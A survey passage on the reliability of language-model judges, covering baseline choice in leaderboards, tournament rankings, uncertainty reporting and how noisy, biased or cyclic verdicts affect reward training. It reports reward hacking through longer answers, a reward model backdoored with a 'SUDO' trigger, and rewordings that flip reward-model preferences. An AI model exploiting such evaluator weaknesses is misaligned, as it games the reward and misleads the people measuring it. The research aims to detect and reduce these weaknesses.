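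Some of the errors that judges appear to share are really errors in the human labels. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons where all three picked a winner, against 3.5% expected if they erred independently. But each comparison had only one human vote, and when that vote is careless, all the judges that chose correctly are counted as wrong together.

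### How the baseline affects the ranking

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlpacaEval's ranking depends on its baseline. They used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge the published answers of 20 models. For each pair of answers, they recorded the probability the judge gave to each one winning. They did this twice with the answers in each order and averaged the four results.

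One study measured cycles by taking three models at a time and counting the instructions on which the judge's preferences broke transitivity. A preference probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. GPT-4 Turbo broke transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability and on 8.4% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of instructions in every case.

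Most of these were not cycles, as the count also includes cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge that prefers A to B with probability 52%, B to C with 52% and A to C with 54% fits the Bradley-Terry model, yet it counts as breaking transitivity. Without the tie range, the rates fell to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the weaker judge no longer looked worse.

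Xu and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on how close a result must be to count as a tie. For each set of three models, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each of the judge's preferences from the other two, then measured how far the prediction was from the actual preference. For example, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Opus, but it won 72%. On this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was about twice as inconsistent a judge as GPT-4 Turbo.

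When the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. A cycle appeared when they kept only one call per comparison, with the answers in random order.

The ranking still changed with the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline once, giving 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same place in all of them, and on average 61% kept their place between any two rankings. The researchers conclude that rankings from a fixed baseline are unreliable. But these figures count a move of one place the same as a move of ten. If the 39% that moved had only swapped places with a neighbour, two rankings would still put about 186 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order.

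A ranking can depend on the baseline even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose one model always writes decent answers, while another writes brilliant ones half the time and terrible ones the other half. Against a strong baseline that only brilliant answers can beat, the erratic model wins 50% of the time and the steady one never wins. Against a weak baseline that beats only terrible answers, the steady model always wins and the erratic one wins 50% of the time. Since strict cycles were rare in the data, such differences between models may explain part of the effect that Xu and colleagues attribute to the judge.

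This also suggests avoiding a very strong or very weak baseline. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tried 22 models as baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it compared each baseline's ranking with the one from a full round-robin. The mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B gave the closest match, with a Kendall's τ of 0.96, while o3, the strongest model, gave the worst, at 0.82. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare.

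A researcher needs about 617 prompts that separate two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better on 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of prompts separate an average pair of models, so the researcher needs 1,372 prompts in total, far more than the benchmark contains.

Even with a good baseline, the ranking was not close to the human one. Averaged over the 22 baselines, τ was 0.90 with the ranking from the judge's own round-robin but only 0.48 with the Chatbot Arena ranking, so most of the disagreement with people probably came from the judge or the choice of prompts.

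### What a tournament gains and costs

Xu and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin, or with a tournament that needs fewer comparisons, which they call SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). SWIM adds models to the ranking one at a time. It first compares a new model with a randomly chosen one and uses a Bradley-Terry fit to give the new model a provisional score. It then repeatedly compares the new model with the closest-scoring model it hasn't yet been compared with, updating the fit each time. If M models are already ranked, SWIM compares the new model with about log₂ M of them.

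The table gives the number of judge calls for 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, at four calls per pair of answers. The last two columns give Spearman's ρ with Chatbot Arena's ranking, before and after correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | Pairs of models compared | Judge calls | Opponents for a 21st model | ρ, uncorrected | ρ, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
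| One baseline | 19 | 61,180 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| SWIM | 65 | 209,300 | 5 | close to round-robin | not tested |
| Round-robin | 190 | 611,800 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With the length correction, the round-robin raised Kendall's τ from 0.82 to 0.86, so four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as in Chatbot Arena. The gain is small for ten times as many calls, and part of it may come from judging each pair of answers in both orders rather than from the extra opponents. SWIM nearly matched the round-robin's result with about a third of the calls.

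Correcting for length raised ρ by 0.14 for the fixed baseline, while the round-robin without the correction raised it by only 0.04. A preference for long answers favours the same wordy models against every opponent, so adding opponents does little to remove the bias.

### Which choices mattered most

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 models while varying the prompts, the judge, the type of question and the method of aggregation. They compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's from July 2024. The table shows Spearman's ρ for four of their 12 judges on the 500 prompts of the original Arena-Hard. Every column except the first uses a Bradley-Terry fit to the scores or choices.

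| Judge | Scores, averaged | Scores, turned into wins | Choice of two answers | Choice on a five-point scale | Choice against GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The choice of judge affected the correlation most. When judges simply chose between two answers, ρ ranged from 0.28 for an early Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to 0.94 for GPT-4o. The type of question made little difference for the two GPT-4 models but a large one for Llama, which ranked models almost as well as the GPT-4 models when it compared answers but much worse when it scored them. Asking judges to compare answers on a five-point scale, from much worse to much better, usually lowered the correlation.

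The correlation also depended on the prompts. For all 12 judges, simple choices gave a higher correlation on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard was not better in every test, although Gao and colleagues write that it was. For example, when Llama scored answers one at a time and the researchers turned the scores into wins, ρ was 0.88 on AlpacaEval and 0.72 on Arena-Hard.

The aggregation method hardly mattered when judges simply chose between answers. Win rates and Bradley-Terry scores gave the same correlations in the full round-robin, as expected when all pairs are compared equally often. The method mattered a great deal when judges scored answers, but no method was always best. Converting Llama's scores on AlpacaEval into wins raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.88, because Llama gave most answers nearly the same score and the averages hid the small differences. Converting Mixtral's scores on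 Arena-Hard into wins lowered ρ from 0.67 to 0.27.

Comparing every pair of 18 models on 500 prompts, in both orders, takes 153,000 calls, while scoring each answer once takes 9,000. When Gao and colleagues limited both methods to the same number of calls, using more prompts worked better than making more comparisons on each prompt. Repeated comparisons on one prompt reuse the same answers, so a model that happens to write a poor answer loses many of them.

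The correlations are high partly because the models vary widely in quality. The researchers recalculated Kendall's τ using only pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, leaving out pairs whose human ratings were too uncertain to separate. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval answers, τ was about 0.7 over all pairs but 0.25 lower over pairs within about 40 points of each other. The judge therefore ordered roughly three in four of these close pairs the same way as the human ratings. Developers who compare two versions of the same model usually face differences of this size.

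Gao and colleagues found that the judges that best matched people on single pairs did not always rank models best, even when both tests used the same prompts and human labels. A developer who wants to rank models should therefore test a judge on ranking models.

### Why tiers are safer than exact ranks

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, measured how precisely their own benchmark ranks 39 models on tasks from German public administration. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each model's score by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test items. They counted how many pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking had intervals that did not overlap, and how many models had intervals that overlapped the leader's.

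| Task | Range of scores | Average gap between neighbours | Neighbours with separate intervals | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.46–0.78 | 0.008 | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Answering questions | 0.49–0.70 | 0.006 | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Finding topics | 0.33–0.67 | 0.009 | 1 of 38 | 7 |

Part of each score came from a judge, GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers ran it ten times on the same 200 items, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, the confidence interval for its average score was 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on what it assessed. That is at least as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models. The full benchmark uses more items and other metrics, so the judge adds less noise to the final scores, but a model could still move up or down a place on a rerun.

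Placing a model in a tier is a weaker claim than giving it an exact rank, and is more likely to hold. Sixteen models share the top tier for answering questions, so an office could choose among them by price or energy use without a measurable loss of quality. Calling the top-scoring model the best would imply a difference that the data can't confirm.

Tiers still depend on how the researchers compare scores and weight datasets. Two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. With equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is significant if the scores are independent. Because the models answer the same items, comparing them item by item can detect even smaller differences. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted their datasets by size instead of equally, the top tier for answering questions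 shrank from 16 models to 4.

When three judges from different companies scored the same answers, their scores varied two to four times as much as one judge's scores did between runs. The confidence intervals in the table don't include this variation between judges.

### What to report about uncertainty

Resampling the prompts shows how much a ranking would change with different prompts, but it assumes that the judge's scores are right. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show why relying on this assumption can give false confidence. If answers are only right or wrong, a judge with the same error rates for every model will rank the models correctly given enough data, as long as it is more likely to pass right answers than wrong ones. With three or more score levels, equal error rates across models no longer guarantee a correct ranking, even with unlimited data.

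Suppose one model's answers all deserve a 2 out of 3, while 60% of another's deserve a 3 and 40% deserve a 1. The second model is better, averaging 2.2. But a judge that scores every 2 as a 3 will give the first model an average of 3.0 and rank it first. The judge applies the same rule to both models, and more scoring would not reveal the mistake. Vossler and colleagues therefore include a range of assumptions about the judge's errors when calculating their intervals. In some tests, this raised the share of intervals that contained the true value by 30%.

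People who publish a leaderboard should give each model a range of plausible ranks as well as a score. They can estimate this range by resampling the prompts many times, keeping all the verdicts on each prompt together, and rebuilding the ranking each time. Resampling single verdicts would treat them as independent and make the ranges far too narrow. For example, a round-robin of 20 models on AlpacaEval produces 152,950 comparisons between answers, but they come from only 805 instructions.

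Researchers should also name the exact version of the judge, its prompt and any baseline, and state how they handled ties and the order of the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend reporting how often comparisons with the baseline separate the other models. A second judge can show how much the ranking depends on the first, but agreement is weak evidence if the two share a bias. A sample of human labels for each model is a better check because it can show whether the judge overrates some models more than others.

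## What inconsistent judgments do when used as a training reward

A model trained with a judge's verdicts as its reward can learn the judge's faults. How much harm those faults do depends on whether the verdicts are random, biased or cyclic.

### From verdicts to rewards

A judge's verdicts can train a chat model in two main ways, and Ji and colleagues suggested both with ChatGPT as the judge. The verdicts can train a reward model, whose scores the chat model then learns to raise, or they can serve directly as the reward.

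Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, used the second route. The chat model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares every pair, and each answer's score depends on its wins and losses. Training then rescales the scores within the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four answers have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, their wins minus losses are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

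A trained reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so its mistakes persist while the chat model learns. A judge gives new verdicts at every step, so an accidental error at one step may not recur at the next.

### Random flips shrink the margin

Random errors affect training labels as they affect a leaderboard: they shrink the better answer's lead but do not reverse it, as long as they flip fewer than half of the verdicts. If people prefer answer A with probability p and each verdict is flipped with probability e, the recorded share for A is

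p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If p = 0.80 and e = 0.136, the average flip rate in Yagubyan's experiment, the recorded share for A is 0.136 + 0.728 × 0.80, or about 0.72. A still wins most comparisons, but a majority vote now needs 13 labels instead of 7 to favour A with 95% probability.

The loss is uneven when a Bradley-Terry model turns these shares into scores.

| True share for A | Recorded share | True score gap | Recorded score gap |
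|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 2.94 | 1.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 1.79 |

No recorded share can exceed 1 − e, so with these flips no pair compared directly can show a gap above 1.85. Noise therefore compresses large differences most. An answer that nearly everyone rejects looks only somewhat worse than one that most people reject, so the reward steers the chat model away from it less strongly.

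The derivation assumes the same flip rate for every pair, but Yagubyan's judges were almost always consistent on half of the pairs and close to evenly split on a few. For a pair with a flip rate of e = 0.5, the recorded share is 0.50 whatever the true preference, and collecting more labels will not recover that preference.

Rescaling the scores within each group causes another problem on the second route. If four answers are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, one answer may win all three of its comparisons by luck. Its advantage is then 1.34, the same as for an answer that really is the best of the four. These errors cancel out over many prompts, but each one changes the model for no reason. Forcing a choice between equal answers can therefore make training worse, whereas a judge that called every pair a tie would give all four answers an advantage of zero.

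On the first route, random flips can turn into lasting errors. A reward model learns from a limited number of labels, so it overrates some answers by accident, and training then steers the language model towards those answers. If 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 on average. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) likewise says that optimising against an evaluator amplifies its errors instead of averaging over them. More labels reduce the reward model's errors, provided the flips are random.

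### Training can exploit a bias

Collecting more labels does not correct a systematic bias, because the new labels have the same bias. This holds for both leaderboards and training, but the bias matters more in training because the model can change its answers. Suppose adding 100 words to an answer raises its score as much as correcting a factual mistake. Adding words is much easier, so the model may learn to do that first. Length then accounts for a larger share of its reward, even though the judge's bias has not changed.

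*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run that shows a pattern of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B was trained with RLCF, an existing method in which a judge scores an answer on each item of a checklist and a weighted sum of the scores becomes the reward. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.1% to 41.4%, but its win rate corrected for the evaluating judge's preference for long answers fell from 25.3% to 17.2%. Longer answers probably account for the apparent improvement, though the paper gives no margin of error and people did not compare the answers.

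A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is too lenient or too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges' decisions with human-reviewed labels for 624 claims and the web pages cited for them. The judges decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. On support, their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals. F1 combines the share of passed citations that deserved to pass with the share of deserving citations that the judge passed.

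Judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in how many bad citations they accepted and how many good ones they rejected. About 115 of the 624 claims had real support. A hypothetical judge that passes 85 of these and 40 unsupported claims has an F1 of 0.71, and so does one that passes 105 supported and 77 unsupported claims. But the second judge rewards nearly twice as many bad citations, so a model trained on its judgments would have more chances to learn that a plausible-looking source is enough.

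Leung and colleagues tested the judges but did not train a model on their verdicts. They cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training against weak judges produced gains that stronger judges did not confirm. They also cite evidence that a weak supervisor can improve a stronger model if its signal points in the right direction. A high error rate alone therefore doesn't show that a judge is unfit to supply a reward.

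### Reward models that reverse after a rewording

By design, an ordinary reward model gives the same ranking when a comparison is repeated or the order of the texts is swapped, and its rankings contain no cycles. But the ranking can reverse when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this fault as a reversal in a reward model's scores. The model scores the better of two answers higher at first, but scores the worse one higher after a change to the prompt or the answers that keeps their substance and doesn't affect which answer people prefer. In the paper's experiments, three kinds of change caused such reversals in four reward models.

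The researchers measured which words in an answer most affected its score and had GPT-4o replace those words with equivalents. They repeated this on both answers until the reward model's preference flipped. In one example, the better answer suggested deep breathing instead of alcohol, while the worse one expressed happiness that the user enjoyed drinking. After light rewording, the reward model gave the worse answer a higher score.

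They also added a warning to the end of the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse one saying that it was helpful and safe. This change less clearly preserves meaning, because a reader might reasonably take the warning seriously. The third change added the trigger word "SUDO" to the prompt, which affected a reward model that had been poisoned in training to reverse its preferences when the word appeared.

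To try to repair the reward model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small added component to correct the reward using these features. The table shows how often this restored the right preference in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and how often the reward model stayed right on unaltered pairs.

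| Test set and change | Reversed pairs put right | Unaltered pairs still right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, rewording | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Harmlessness, added sentences | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Truthfulness, rewording | 51.7% | 100% |
| Truthfulness, added sentences | 92.3% | 98.7% |

The repair worked much better on added sentences than on rewording. Sensitivity to rewording is the more worrying fault, because a chat model chooses its wording with every answer. The test used only altered pairs on which the reward model had reversed its preference, so the figures show how many known reversals the repair fixed, but not how often a reward model reverses on ordinary text.

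The researchers did not train a chat model against these reward models. In such training, nobody would need to search for the damaging words on purpose. If some phrasing raised the score without improving the answer, the chat model could find it by trial and error. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves to later work whether this would happen often enough to matter.

### How a cycle disappears from the reward

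A Bradley-Terry fit can't represent a stable cycle, so the reward doesn't reflect the preferences in it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and each pair is compared equally often. Each answer then averages 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 win over its two comparisons, so all three get the same score. More data doesn't recover the cycle, because it brings the fitted scores closer to equal.

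A lopsided cycle has a stranger effect, such as when A beats B 90% of the time, but B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time.

| Answer | Average wins over two comparisons | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | −0.42 |

The fit ranks A first, C second and B third, which contradicts two of the three preferences. A comes first because it beats B so often, although C usually beats A. A chat model trained on this reward would learn to write A.

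The second route has the same problem if an answer's reward is its number of wins. If each pair of answers is judged once and the verdicts form a cycle, each answer has one win and one loss, so all three have an advantage of zero. If one of the verdicts was an accident, it makes sense for a developer to try to recover the real ranking it hides, but no such ranking exists if the judge would return the same cycle every time.

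### Removing cycles as noise

Liu and colleagues take the first view. They measure a judge's cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts on which its verdicts on four answers contain at least one cycle. A tie counts as no verdict. In a 2026 revision, the rate on the RewardBench 2 benchmark ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that picked every winner at random would have a rate of 62.5%.

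Their method looks for the ranking that fits the most verdicts and deletes the verdicts that contradict it. It repeatedly places an unbeaten answer at the front of the ranking and an answer with no wins at the back. If there is neither, it takes the answer with the highest score, which is its wins minus its losses. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B each score 1, and C and D each score −1. The method can rank them A, B, C, D and delete D's win over A. The scores then become 2, 1, −1 and −2, with no ties.

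The method can identify the verdict that doesn't fit only when the other verdicts favor one order. If the only verdicts are that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, deleting any one of them leaves a ranking. The method has to pick one to delete, and the rewards may become 1, 0 and −1, whereas counting wins minus losses would give all three texts zero. The resulting rewards express a preference that the verdicts don't support, though such choices may average out over many prompts.

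In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and random errors, 85% of the verdicts the method deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. The simulations assume that a judge's errors are random and that a true ranking exists, so the result supports the method if both are true. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete valid preferences when cycles are genuine, and Chawla and colleagues found evidence that some cycles are.

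### Accurate judges with more cycles

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four judging prompts and found that its cycle rate and accuracy did not improve together. The last two columns show how Qwen3-14B scored on Arena-Hard after training on the verdicts from each prompt.

| Judging prompt | Accuracy | Prompts with a cycle | Trained on plain win rates | Trained with cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
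| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.4 |

The most accurate prompt produced the most cycles. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious prompts yield more ties, and a pair without a winner can't be part of a cycle. P4's low cycle rate may therefore be a poor measure of the judge's consistency.

With plain win rates, the model trained on the least accurate prompt did best. This could mean that a consistent reward matters as much as an accurate one, but the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

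The same figures suggest that most of this judge's errors were not random. With P2, excluding ties, it was wrong on 14.3% of the comparisons that involved the correct answer. If it made independent errors at that rate on all six pairs, about 34% of prompts would contain a cycle. An independent error rate of only 2.3% would produce the observed 6.7%. Ties explain part of the difference, and confusing two neighbours in a ranking, which creates no cycle, may explain some of it too. But a judge that consistently ranks a wrong answer too high makes errors without creating cycles, and deleting cycles does not correct those errors.

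### How much the trained models gained

Liu and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 real user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. GPT-4.1 then assessed the results. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs for Arena-Hard. MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and cover the opening questions.

| Reward | Qwen3-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-14B, MT-Bench | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench |
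|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 6.58 |
| Separate scores from 1 to 10 | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93 | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.32 |
| Win rate in the group | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 6.89 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 7.87 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 7.31 |
| Cycles removed | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 7.46 |

On Arena-Hard, removing cycles raised the larger model's result by 1.3 points over plain win rates, and the smaller model's by 0.6. The standard error of the 1.3-point gain is about 0.7, so chance could account for it. But removing cycles also gave better results with each of the four judging prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, which makes a small real gain more plausible. On MT-Bench, the gains over win rates were about half a point, far larger than the variation between runs. Scoring each text separately, which can't produce cycles, gave most of that improvement.

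Another result shows how easily a one-point difference can arise on Arena-Hard. HodgeRank, a method that fits scores to all the verdicts by least squares, reached 52.5 with the larger model, 0.9 points higher than plain win rates. When every pair has a winner, HodgeRank's scores are wins minus losses, divided by the number of answers. Rescaling within the group removes the division, so the two methods should train the model identically except in groups with ties.

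Liu and colleagues also compared the two ways of using a judge in training. Qwen3-8B scored 50.0 on Arena-Hard when trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 52.5 when trained with their own method. Training on the judge's plain win rates gave 51.9, so removing cycles explains little of the gap. The judge was four times the size of the reward model, and the two runs used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that either way is better.

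### Filtering the data that train a judge

Cycles can also enter training one step earlier, when developers train a small judge to imitate a large one. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max on answers to AlpacaEval prompts by 14 models. They showed it every pair of answers in both orders at temperature 0. Within each group of answers connected by a cycle, they ranked the answers by wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. They then trained one set of small judges on all the verdicts and another on those that remained after filtering.

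Filtering lowered non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%. These figures are much higher than the cycle rates in *Voting with the Graph* because the measure is different. They give the share of answers in any group containing a contradiction, and a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie. Ties can make answers non-transitive without a strict cycle, as in Xu and colleagues' count.

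Besides cycles, the filter also removes contradictions between two verdicts on the same pair. If the winner changed with the order of the texts, at least one of the verdicts was removed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on fewer verdicts that depended on position.

Agreement with people rose by only 0.6%, and the Spearman correlation with them by 0.01. The filtered judges became clearly more consistent but hardly more accurate, which fits Tiwari's finding that consistency and accuracy don't always go together. Yu and colleagues tested only the judges, so their results don't show whether a chat model would learn more from the filtered ones.

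### Looking for answers that hold up against any rival

If a judge's preferences contain stable cycles, a developer can look for a policy that no rival policy beats instead of the best answer. A policy here is a model's whole distribution of answers to a prompt.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, a model that always writes A will lose 70% of its comparisons with a rival that always writes C. A model that writes A, B and C equally often will win half of its comparisons with any rival. Against a rival that always writes C, for example, its A, B and C answers win 30%, 70% and 50% of the time, an average of 50%. No model can guarantee more than half, because a rival can always copy it.

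In the lopsided cycle, the policy that no other policy beats writes C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. The Bradley-Terry reward, however, is highest for A. The two approaches can therefore train different behaviour from the same preferences.

Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to judges that use several criteria. They trace cycles to inconsistent judgments on a single criterion and to the merging of several criteria into one verdict. On 100 test prompts, judging each checklist item separately produced fewer cycles than one overall judgment, but did not eliminate them. Their judge averages over five replies and both presentation orders. If the cycle counts used the same averaging, sampling noise and a simple preference for one position are unlikely to explain all the remaining cycles.

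Their training method, PROSPER, tries to raise the model's result on its worst criterion against a strong rival. For one prompt, the quantity it maximises is

the minimum, over criteria and rivals, of (chance of beating the rival + β × the rival's distance from a reference model).

The second term limits the rival to answers that the reference model could plausibly write. It also removes the need to train a second model as the rival, because the method can sample answers from the reference model and give more weight to those that the current model tends to lose to. With β = 0.2, an answer that the current model beats 30% of the time gets about seven times the weight of one that it beats 70% of the time. The method then finds the checklist item on which the current model does worst and trains the model to improve on that item.

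The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5 mini as the evaluator.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with the original model as a fixed rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER with one overall judgment | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Full PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER also differs from RLCF in comparing pairs of answers instead of scoring them singly, so its large gain over RLCF doesn't show that handling cycles helps. The version with a fixed rival is a better comparison. It rewards an answer by its chance of beating one fixed opponent, which is a single number, so cycles between other answers don't affect the reward. Replacing the fixed rival with an adaptive one added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard (only 0.6 after controlling for style) and 4.2 on AlpacaEval.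 The paper reports one result per method and no variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### The price of allowing for cycles

Some methods of this kind first train a general preference model, which predicts how likely one answer is to be preferred over another. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. Formenti and colleagues argue that this flexibility makes the preference model harder to learn and may leave it with more errors that can be exploited during training.

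Their derivation compares two ways of estimating preferences among K answers, with n labels for each pair. A general estimator uses the share of wins in each pair separately. A reward estimator gives each answer one score based on all its comparisons, so every score draws on K − 1 pairs. If single scores really do explain the preferences, then with probability 1 − δ the largest error for any pair is at most

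√(ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n)) for the general estimator, and

√(2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / (nK²)) for the reward estimator.

The first limit is larger by a factor that grows roughly with √K. For 16 answers, 20 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the limits are 0.46 and 0.19. The general estimator would need five to six times as many labels to lower its limit to 0.19.

This is a calculation about upper limits, not a result from training, and it assumes that there are no cycles, where a reward model has the right form. With the 70% cycle, a reward model predicts 50% for each pair and is wrong by 20 points however many labels it has. A general model with 25 labels for a pair has a standard error of about 9 points. The general model is therefore better if cycles are large and labels plentiful, and the reward model is better if cycles are small or rare. The difference in labels needed may be smaller than √K in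 practice, because a neural network that compares pairs can apply what it learns from one pair to similar ones.

The argument also does not apply directly to PROSPER, which gets fresh comparisons from a judge and does not train a general preference model. This flexibility requires extra judge calls, and any bias that the judge repeats can still affect the results.

A small experiment by Formenti and colleagues shows that general preference models make many errors that a model could learn to exploit in training. They trained five preference models on different data and compared the average prediction with labels from another language model. The average did not match these labels on 24.3% of new pairs, and on 40.6% of the 10% of pairs where the five models disagreed most. Disagreement between models can therefore show where extra human labels would be most useful, though it does not reveal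 errors that all five share.

Formenti and colleagues also trained chat models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one to write answers that kept disagreement among the five models low, even when a separate model searched for the alternative that caused the most disagreement. They trained another with Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats according to one preference model. The labelling model preferred the first chat model's answers 54.9% of the time. But they trained no comparable chat model on an ordinary reward model, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that general preference models are easier to exploit.

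### Which claims rest on training runs

| Work | What the researchers trained | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Chat models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | Effect of removing cycles from the reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters | Effect of training against adaptive rivals |
| Yu and colleagues | Judges | Consistency and human agreement of the judges |
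| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Corrections to reward models | Reversals after changes in wording |
| Leung and colleagues | Nothing | Direction of judges' errors on citations |
| Formenti and colleagues on label costs | Nothing | A derivation |

Even the two studies that trained chat models on judges' verdicts did not separate the effects of random, biased and cyclic errors. A direct test would make three copies of a set of reliable labels and flip the same number of labels in each. The flips would be random in the first copy, always favour the longer answer in the second, and create cycles in the third. Comparing models trained on the three copies would show which kind of error does the most harm when label accuracy is the same.

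People would also have to compare the results, because language models assessed the trained chat models in all of these experiments. If the evaluator shares a bias with the judge that supplied the reward, a chat model that has learned to exploit that bias will appear to have improved.
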